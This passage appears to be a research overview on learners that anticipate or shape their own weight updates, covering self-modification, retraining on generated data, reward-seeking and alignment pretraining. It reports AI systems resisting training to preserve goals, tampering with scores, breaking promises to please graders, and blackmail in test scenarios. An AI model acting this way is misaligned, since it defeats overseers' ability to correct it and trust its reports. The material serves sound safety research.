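Among the general solutions to the grain-of-truth problem, by contrast, agents that use reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. The strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually approaches the right answer, but with no way to tell how close any guess is.

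Meulemans and colleagues also design an oracle that answers questions only about the agents' shared predictor. It stays closer to ordinary Bayesian prediction because it gives no weight to programs that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary answers. But it requires all agents to have the same prior and limits how often they can consult it for each action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

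In both designs, every agent must use the same oracle, which in effect fixes one consistent set of mutual predictions for all of them. Real agents would have to find such a set themselves. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations, such as neural networks, to lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the theory's benefit would remain.

An agent that looks one step ahead can learn from its history that its decisions keep improving, and expect them to improve further. In these idealised agents, the history and Bayes' rule fully determine the agent's beliefs, so an agent that could predict how its history will continue could also predict its later beliefs. A neural network's weights also depend on the training algorithm, the order of the data and what its developers choose to reward, so it could predict its future actions well without being able to predict its future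 weights, or how an action today would change them.

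## Agents that can anticipate changes to their own weights

An agent's actions can change its own weights during training. If a delivery robot earns a reward for cutting through a yard, its training algorithm makes it more likely to cut through yards in the future. A robot that plans for tomorrow therefore has to predict how today's training will change its weights, as well as what the traffic will be like.

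### Adding the weights to the state

The state s of a Markov decision process isn't enough to predict the future of an agent that keeps learning, because its later actions depend on weights that s leaves out. A parameter-augmented state (s, θ) includes the agent's current parameters, and an update rule U gives the next ones:

θ′ = U(θ, s, a, r)

The action a now affects the reward r, the next state s′ and the next parameters θ′. The agent's expected total reward is

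V(s, θ) = expected value of r + γV(s′, θ′)

where γ is the discount factor and the next action comes from the policy with parameters θ′.

Suppose the delivery robot plans its route today but will follow its habits tomorrow. The main road is fastest but drains the battery. Cutting through the yard saves the battery, but the reward for doing so strengthens a habit that will send the robot back there tomorrow, when the gate will be shut. The side street is slower but has neither problem.

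| Route today | Parcels today | Parcels tomorrow if the weights stayed the same | Parcels tomorrow after the update | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Yard | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Side street | 7 | 9 | 9 | 16 |

- A myopic learner considers only today's reward. It takes the main road and delivers 15 parcels in total.
- A learner that is blind to U plans for both days but assumes that its weights won't change. It takes the yard, expecting 18 parcels, and delivers 10.
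- A learner that plans over its own updates takes the side street and delivers 16.

In this example, planning ahead with a wrong forecast of one's own weights is worse than not planning at all.

It is hard for a model to correctly predict how its own weights will change. Developers of large models usually compute each update from many answers at once, so a single answer barely changes the weights, and its effect depends on all the others. The model also can't inspect its own weights the way it reads a prompt.

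### Judging the future by present or later goals

Foresight about updates can help or harm, depending on which goals the agent uses to judge its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) studies agents that can rewrite themselves directly. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The utility function is the agent's goal and scores each step between 0 and 1. In terms of the parameter-augmented state, such an agent can set θ′ to any value.

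One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that careful play earns an average of 0.5 per move by the original goal, careless play earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9. Once the agent has made the change, it has no reason to play carefully. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of judging the change:

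| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Policy assumed for later moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later goal | Present or later policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present goal | Present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present goal | Later policy | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because a score of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest total possible. The ignorant agent does not account for U and assumes it will keep playing carefully either way, so it is indifferent to the change and might ruin its play by accident. Only the realistic agent both predicts that its later self would play badly and judges that by its present goal.

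Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will only adopt policies that also act optimally by its original goal in every situation that actually arises. If a new policy would act worse after some observation, keeping the first policy would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other. The new policy therefore has a lower expected value, and the agent rejects it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. The proof by Everitt and colleagues also covers realistic agents that break ties arbitrarily.

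The theorem implies that the agent will preserve its original goal, which may not be what the designers wanted. The chess agent could still tamper with the game program so that it reported wins. A realistic agent may also switch off its own exploration, or stop learning its goals from people, if exploring or learning would lower its expected score under its current goal. For the same reason, an agent that expects training to change its goals may have an incentive to resist that training, even if the new goals would be better.

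Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification. They define a policy as a rule that maps the whole history to the next action, so a Q-learning agent follows a single policy throughout, even though its response to a given state changes as it learns. The parameter-augmented state splits this policy into the current weights and the rule that updates them. An agent can follow such a policy without being able to predict how its weights will change.

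### A dilemma against one's past self

A learner can also act as if it had planned over its own updates without having any model of them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this in small experiments. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by its own behaviour. Some systems are designed to cause such a change, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions. But a news recommender can also raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

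Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present whenever a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, the recommender's incentive to drive readers away may stay hidden if its training counts only the current click.

Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward is 1 if it cooperated last time, minus 1/2 if it cooperates now, minus a constant 1/2:

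| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1. A planner therefore cooperates if its discount factor γ is above 1/2, while a myopic learner, with γ = 0, should defect every time. Always cooperating earns a reward of 0 per step, and always defecting earns −1/2.

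The designers want the agent to defect here. They chose a myopic learner, one that maximizes only immediate reward, because it has no incentive to change the environment for a later benefit. Each agent consists of a single number that sets its probability of defecting, and it can't see its previous move. REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, adjusts that number to raise the immediate reward. Agents trained this way almost never learned to cooperate.

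Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, it scored each learner by its reward on the last step, overwrote the worst 20 percent with copies of the top 20 percent, weights included, and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. The reward function was unchanged, and each learner still optimised only its immediate reward. But large populations often ended up mostly cooperating, especially when T was small.

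A second test used supervised learning. A forecaster predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast is zero for each. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Forecasting above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round and reduces it by the first number's variance in the next. Ordinary gradient descent left the forecasts near zero, while population-based training often pushed the second forecast above 0.5.

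### How learners without foresight came to cooperate

Part of the explanation is that population-based training has a longer time horizon than the learners. If the interval T is 10 steps, a learner that cooperates throughout scores 0 on the last step and one that defects throughout scores −1/2, so population-based training keeps the cooperator's weights. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over T steps. The learners again cooperated, but only when T was greater than 1.

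Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five learners all cooperate and so receive 0. If one starts to defect, it gets 1/2, and the algorithm copies it over another learner. The copy also gets 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated on the previous step. By then the original defector is getting −1/2, less than the cooperators. Since defectors outscore cooperators only on the first step after a switch, they soon become the lowest scorers, and copies of cooperators eventually replace them. Selection by current reward favors cooperation here because a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous action.

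The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tested ε-greedy Q-learning agents that kept an average reward for each action and explored 10 percent of the time. Suppose such an agent spends half its time mostly cooperating and half mostly defecting, taking the other action 5 percent of the time in each phase. Within either phase, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But because the agent usually repeats its previous action, cooperating looks better over the whole run, averaging about −0.1 compared with about −0.4 for defecting.

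In 10 of the 30 Q-learning runs, the agent mostly cooperated. The paper plots five of the 30 runs in its main text, and in three of those the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers hand-picked the starting conditions, setting the previous move to "cooperate" and giving each agent one made-up memory of defecting for −1/2. Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect. Cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps, so it isn't just a brief phase of learning. The result proves that myopic Q-learning can fail in this way, but it is weak evidence that it often does.

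None of these agents had room to represent an update rule, and the one-number agents couldn't store their last move. If we judged them by behaviour alone, though, we might conclude that they were planning for their later selves.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to hide the incentive again. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy at each step. If a learner cooperates, its own reward still falls by 1/2, but the later reward of 1 goes to the rival that moves into its copy next.

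Swapping contexts reduced cooperation and high forecasts in both tests to near their levels without population-based training. The main exception was a population of 10 with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

The method failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrived, the recommender put one article at the top, and the reader clicked on something. Readers became more loyal to the service the more they liked the top article, and their interest in that type of article always grew. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks.

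Population-based training, which selected recommenders for accuracy, improved predictions faster than ordinary training did. Readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up the whole audience. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent. At lower accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, so it seems only fairly good predictors could benefit from changing their readers.

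Context swapping did not significantly change the drift here, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. In the dilemma, by contrast, every copy rewards the same behaviour. A real service would have the same problem, since groups of readers who have seen different articles are no longer interchangeable.

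Hiding an incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour stops. The simulated readers also changed under ordinary training, because the researchers wrote the simulation so that every recommendation shifts interests. They found that the extra drift persisted across a range of settings, as long as the audience started out evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Language models that write their own training data

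Language models can now influence their own updates much more directly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes the text it will then train on. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, such as a list of the passage's implications. The training program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, which changes its weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again, and its score is the reward for writing that self-edit.

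Zweiger and colleagues state that the reinforcement-learning state has to include both the context C and the model's weights θ, because the same self-edit can help one set of weights and do little for another. Their working system therefore has a parameter-augmented state, but the model sees only C because its weights are too large to put in a prompt. Rewards measured on an older version of the model go out of date, so the training program has to test each self-edit on the current version, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

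The reward therefore depends on θ in two ways, because the weights determine both which self-edit the model writes and how well the model learns from it. SEAL's training rule uses only the first dependence and treats the reward as fixed with respect to θ, which is again a stop-gradient. In effect, the rule trains the model to write self-edits that suit its weights, but it doesn't deliberately move the weights towards values that would help the model learn better from any given self-edit.

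After two rounds of this training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote slightly more useful notes for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did:

| Training text | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
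| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In a separate test on visual puzzles, a model with one billion parameters chose its own learning rate and ways of varying the example puzzles. SEAL raised the share of successful self-edits from 20 to 72.5 percent, compared with 100 percent for a configuration designed by people. The test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

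SEAL rewards a self-edit only for its effect after a single update. When the researchers had the model learn one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Training did not penalise forgetting, so a self-edit that helped with the current passage but damaged knowledge of earlier ones could still earn full reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for lost knowledge, which would encourage the model to plan over a longer series of updates.

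*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as an executable procedure that specifies how a system "intends to modify itself" to perform better later. The evidence from SEAL doesn't justify the word "intends". Reinforcement learning led the model to write more detailed notes, but such notes may help almost any model learn, and simply prompting for longer self-edits also worked well. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write the notes instead, in which case the writer wouldn't be predicting its own weights.

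If a model could predict which of several self-edits would help it most, including when the best edit differs from one model to another, that would be better evidence that it represents its own updates. SEAL shows that training can produce useful self-edits, but it does not test for this ability.

### Caring about the grader

A model trained with reinforcement learning also affects its next weights through its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that wanted to control its updates would therefore have a reason to study the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking, defined as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

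Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing the model's beliefs:

1. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about what the grader rewards and what some other party wants. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
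2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

A copy that follows the grader in both cases is reward-seeking by this measure. Setting the two parties against each other matters because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models treated those wishes as a clue to everyone else's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

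Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. On coding tasks, as training went on, the model increasingly chose what the grader rewarded over what users and developers wanted.

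Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. But the results on o3 cover mostly coding, and the documents had side effects. After reading them, both copies of the early o3 broke fewer promises than the original had, perhaps because the documents made honesty more prominent.

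The trend may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Even a strong effect doesn't show that the model represents its own updates. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, where approval is an end in itself, from instrumental reward-seeking, where approval serves some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Their measure can't separate the two. A model that seeks high scores for their own sake has to represent what the grader wants, but not the fact that scores change its weights. It might seek the grader's approval just as strongly in a final exam, after which nobody will train it again.

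Researchers could test for a representation of U by giving two copies of the model the same beliefs about what the grader likes, but teaching one that the score changes its weights and the other that the score is only logged. If the copies then behaved differently, that would suggest that the model takes its future weights into account.

### Traits that spread without a plan

Reward-seeking could also become more common during training without any model aiming for it. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, with w for the factor by which selection multiplies an individual's share of the population and z for the trait,

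change in average z = covariance of w and z ÷ average w

For a language model, the population is its possible answers. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 70 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones are long. Suppose also that the grader scores only correctness, and that training doubles the odds of a correct answer. Then w is 2 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. The covariance between w and being long is 0.1 and the average w is 1.5, so the share of long answers rises by 0.1/1.5, or about 7 percentage points, from 50 to 57 percent.

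*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to follow traits through reinforcement learning. It simulated a policy with a fixed list of possible actions, where the reward depended on an action's quality and traits were only correlated with quality. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively. The policy was only a list of probabilities, so it couldn't have predicted either change.

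Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which breaks the change in a trait's frequency into the separate pressures that training exerts on it. It is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove the cause. Like the Price equation, it describes the update from outside the model. It could help explain why a model came to care about its grader, but it could describe a model's training perfectly even if the model couldn't predict its own next update.

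Variety in training may be one such pressure. A habit that works in a single environment earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. If real models behave this way, differences in training variety might partly explain why o3 showed the effect and Olmo 3 did not, although the two models differ in many other ways.

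## Models trained on their own output

SEAL trains a model on notes that the model wrote moments earlier. Something similar happens more slowly when text from a language model ends up on the web and developers collect it to train the model's successor. The old model's parameters then help produce the data that the new one has to predict, even if nobody acted on a prediction.

Let P* be the distribution of text written by people, and P_θ the distribution of text that the model with parameters θ generates. If generated text makes up a share λ of the next training set, the distribution map is

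D(θ) = (1 − λ)P* + λP_θ

Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, a flexible enough model with unlimited data matches its training data exactly. Each round of retraining therefore gives

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that retraining a model on a mix of human text and its own output multiplies the model's distance from human text by λ each round, where λ is the share of the data that is generated. This means λ plays the same role as the contraction factor ρ. Even if 90 percent of the data is generated, the distance shrinks a hundredfold in 44 rounds. If all of it is generated, every model is stable, so retraining changes nothing and doesn't correct the model's mistakes.

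The formula leaves out three things that can go wrong in practice. A limited sample misses rare material, so variety disappears. Selecting some outputs over others, or influencing some outcomes more than others, can amplify a bias. And a model trained on text about AI may learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

### How variety disappears

Suppose the model is a bell curve, and in each round we draw 100 numbers from the current curve and fit a new curve to them. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the current curve's mean, so the new variance is on average 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 of the old one. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13 percent, because a few runs in which the variance stays high pull the average up.

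The usual correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance, keeps the average variance at its original value but doesn't prevent the collapse. Half of all runs still end with less than about 36 percent of the original variance. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, use this correction and prove that the average standard deviation still shrinks geometrically towards zero. It falls by about a quarter of a percent per round with 100 numbers, and more slowly with larger samples.

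The curve's centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 rounds without the correction. Ten developers who ran this process separately would end up with ten narrow curves in different places.

Language models trained on their own output lose rare material first. A phrase that occurs in one sentence out of a thousand has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase has no examples from which to learn it.

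### Keeping real data in the loop

Real data changes the result a great deal, even in small amounts:

| Training data in each round | Average variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the latest model | 37% |
| 50 from the latest model and 50 new real ones | 98.7% |
| 100 from the latest model, plus all earlier data, starting with 100 real numbers | 98.4% |

In the last row, each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the one before. The losses are 1 percent, a quarter of a percent, a ninth of a percent and so on, and their total never exceeds about 1.6 percent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this kind of accumulation in 2024.

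Bertrand and colleagues prove a related result for a broad class of models, including image-generating diffusion models. Retraining stays near the best model in the class if the first model is already good and each round includes a large enough share of real data. When they retrained a diffusion model of face photographs only on its own output, its images degraded, but with half real photographs the images stayed about as good as with real photographs alone.

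Keeping old training data also keeps the mistakes in it, which can slow a model's approach to human text. Suppose people write a tenth of the text added in each round, and the starting pool is as large as one round's additions. If developers train only on the newest text, the model's distance from human text halves in about 7 rounds. If they keep everything, the distance after t rounds falls roughly as t^(−0.1), where 0.1 is the human share of the additions, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Halving it then takes about 1,500 rounds.

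Without accumulation, the human share of the training data can shrink each round and the model will still converge to the human distribution, as long as the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model's distance from that distribution after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its starting value. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance never falls below half its starting value. These are theorems about exact fitting to unlimited data, not experiments on language models.

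*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as its training set grows. This is compatible with the stability results, because a stable model can still be worse than one trained on real data. Researchers disagree about what counts as collapse. Some reserve the word for a model that degrades until it is useless, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it whenever the loss is significantly higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

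A developer who scrapes the web may not know λ. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies assume that developers control the loop, know which model generated the text, or have labels. Labels can replace some human text. For example, tests that reject broken programs add information that the model lacked.

### What retraining comes to favour

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* makes a more general claim, of which the mixture of human and generated text is one case. Retraining comes to favour whatever affects outcomes independently of the model, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. The paper assumes that the average outcome for an item x is

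αf*(x) + βh(x)

where f* is the stable signal, h is the deployed prediction, and α and β are their strengths. In its main example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The signal is the video's quality, and the prediction matters because the platform gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place.

Let α be 0.1 and β 0.9, and suppose that video A has a quality of 10 minutes and video B of 5. The first model ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 2 minutes for A and 12 for B. Retraining changes these predictions to 2.8 and 11.3, then to 3.5 and 10.7. After 11 rounds the prediction for A is higher than the one for B, and with further rounds the predictions approach 10 and 5.

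If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit. The paper's remedy is to add δ times the squared prediction to the loss, which divides every retrained prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges if β is positive and less than 1 + δ. With β = 2 and δ = 4, the predictions settle at 0.33 minutes for A and 0.17 for B. The ranking is right, but people watch A for 1.67 minutes, five times the prediction. The platform could instead rescale its predictions to the same overall size after each round, which recovers the ranking no matter how large β is. The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions with either method.

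It also requires the platform to keep showing every video at least occasionally, because a video that nobody sees produces no data.

### How a bias grows

The ranking can be wrong if the model influences some items more than others. Suppose β is 0.5 for video A but 0.9 for video B, perhaps because B's title makes viewers more likely to click when the platform promotes it. The stable prediction, αf*(x)/(1 − β(x)), is 2 minutes for A and 5 for B. B ranks higher even though it is the worse video and both forecasts are exactly right. Larger samples wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

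The stable signal may be a bias. If viewers avoid presenters with a certain accent regardless of what the platform does, retraining will recover that preference as accurately as it recovers quality.

Selecting among a model's own answers can also amplify a tendency. Suppose a model chooses option A 60 percent of the time, and we repeatedly retrain it on the majority choice among five of its answers. It will choose A 68 percent of the time after one round, 81 percent after two, and 95 percent after three. Training on all five answers would have left the figure at 60 percent on average. Consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself, can have a similar effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that it can amplify misaligned tendencies a model already has.

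### Errors that pass from round to round

Each round of retraining on a limited sample inherits the errors of earlier rounds. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how these errors accumulate. For a model with one parameter, the variance V of the estimate follows

Vₜ₊₁ = G′(θₜ)² Vₜ + Σₜ

Here Σₜ is the variance from the newest sample, and G′ is how far the retrained parameter moves per unit change in the deployed one. If G′ stays at 0.57 and Σ doesn't change, V settles at about 1.48 times Σ. Correct error margins are then about 22 percent wider than those that ignore earlier rounds.

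Gao and colleagues simulated a loan market where high interest rates drive away safer borrowers. Under strong feedback, a 95 percent interval computed after a single round contained the stable parameter in only 4.4 percent of 10,000 runs. Repeated retraining raised that share to 92.1 percent, and also accounting for inherited errors raised it to 96.6 percent.

Another experiment applied the method to a small "self-evolving" system. A fixed language model with 1.5 billion parameters could answer questions in a fast or a slow mode, and a separate router learned which mode to use. For each question, the router chose modes for five attempts, and the mode of the best attempt became its training label. The router's choices therefore affected what it learned next. This feedback was weak, so ignoring inherited errors made almost no difference.

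The stable router was not very good. On maths questions, the slow mode scored 0.71 on average and the fast mode 0.11, after a small deduction for long answers. Yet the router chose the slow mode only 56 percent of the time and scored 0.45. If it had chosen the slow mode 90 percent of the time, the most the design allowed, it would have scored about 0.65. A penalty on large parameters probably kept its choices close to an even split between the two modes.

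### Training on descriptions of AI

Web text includes a great deal about AI systems, from science fiction to reports on earlier models. A model acting as an AI assistant may behave the way this text leads it to predict an AI would. Descriptions of misbehaving AI could then help make themselves true, as a newspaper's forecast of a bank run can help cause one.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in their training text about AI. Each answered 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models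 had written thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The remaining questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
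| Web text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good examples affected answers to the textbook questions. The difference persisted after further training on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain as a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

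The experiment is limited because the models were small, each version had only one training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. None of the models went through the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addressed some of these limits in March 2026. It added the same documents to the midtraining of a model similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Midtraining comes between the first training on web text and the later training on tasks, which here was reinforcement learning without safety training. On the original questions, the resulting models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, good and bad documents usually had similar effects, and both left the model at least as well aligned as no documents did.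 On tasks the model carried out by itself, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggested that either kind of document makes alignment more salient to the model. If so, the topic of the text matters more than how the AI in it behaves.

Anthropic reported better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a fictional scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They think the model fell back on expectations from web text in situations its safety training didn't cover. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65 to 19 percent. Such gains persisted through reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues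 (2026) showed that two models given identical fine-tuning can learn different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. Explaining the principles behind good behaviour may therefore work better than telling stories in which an AI makes the right choice, but no experiment has yet compared the two under OpenAI's conditions.

Even when documents give a model a motive, a little contrary training can override it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on documents about AI dispatchers who assign ships under a charter of fairness. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the assignments (2 percent)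 with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent. The model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation, so asking about its values wouldn't have revealed the change. Most of these results come from one invented setting and a single run each, but 2 percent of the examples in real training data could easily favour the wrong motive.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model's values more than web text does, and that one more story about dangerous AI makes very little difference. The group wrote such a story itself, *AI 2027*. The experiments support the second argument, since even the modest effect of bad examples took billions of tokens to produce. They support the first less clearly, because the effect of good examples outlasted some later training. Geodesic Research, the organisation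 behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now describes the method as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through a developer's full training.

None of these experiments trained a model on descriptions produced by its predecessor's own behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes closer. It took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in art, and trained the original GPT-4.1 on that version's descriptions of itself. The original became misaligned too, at slightly higher rates than the model that wrote the descriptions. Descriptions written by the original model had no similar effect. But models can pass on traits through text that doesn't mention them, so the newly trained model may have picked up the misalignment from something other than what the descriptions meant. Having an unrelated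 model reword them before training could help separate the two explanations.

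## How outsiders can exploit a predictable learner

To measure how far other drivers exploit a self-driving car that always yields, we have to compare the outcome with something else. Let u and v be the average payoffs of the learner and the outsider, and let u₀ and v₀ be their payoffs in some comparison case. The outsider exploits the learner if knowing the learner's rule lets it reliably make both of these positive:

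learner's loss = u₀ − u

outsider's gain = v − v₀

The learner's result can be compared with what it would get by declining to play, or with what it would get by committing in advance to its best policy and having the outsider respond. The second comparison is more demanding because it also counts what the learner could have gained. Unqualified applicants who use coaching to get past a bank's published cutoff profit from knowing its rule. The bank's losses in a recession don't count as exploitation, because nobody gains them by knowing the rule.

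An outsider may be able to exploit a fixed decision rule in a single encounter. Exploiting the way a learner updates takes longer, because the outsider first has to give the learner experiences that will mislead it later.

### A seller who predicts the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

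A box that the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so it is worth $0.75 on average. The buyer therefore loses an average of $0.25 by taking it, while declining would have cost nothing.

A causal decision theorist buys a box anyway, because it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the contents. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or no purchase. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. That box seems to the buyer to be worth at least $1.50, for a profit of at least $0.50. After paying, the buyer takes its own purchase into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

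The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she were right 55 percent of the time, she could use $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, but would lose 5.5 cents on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

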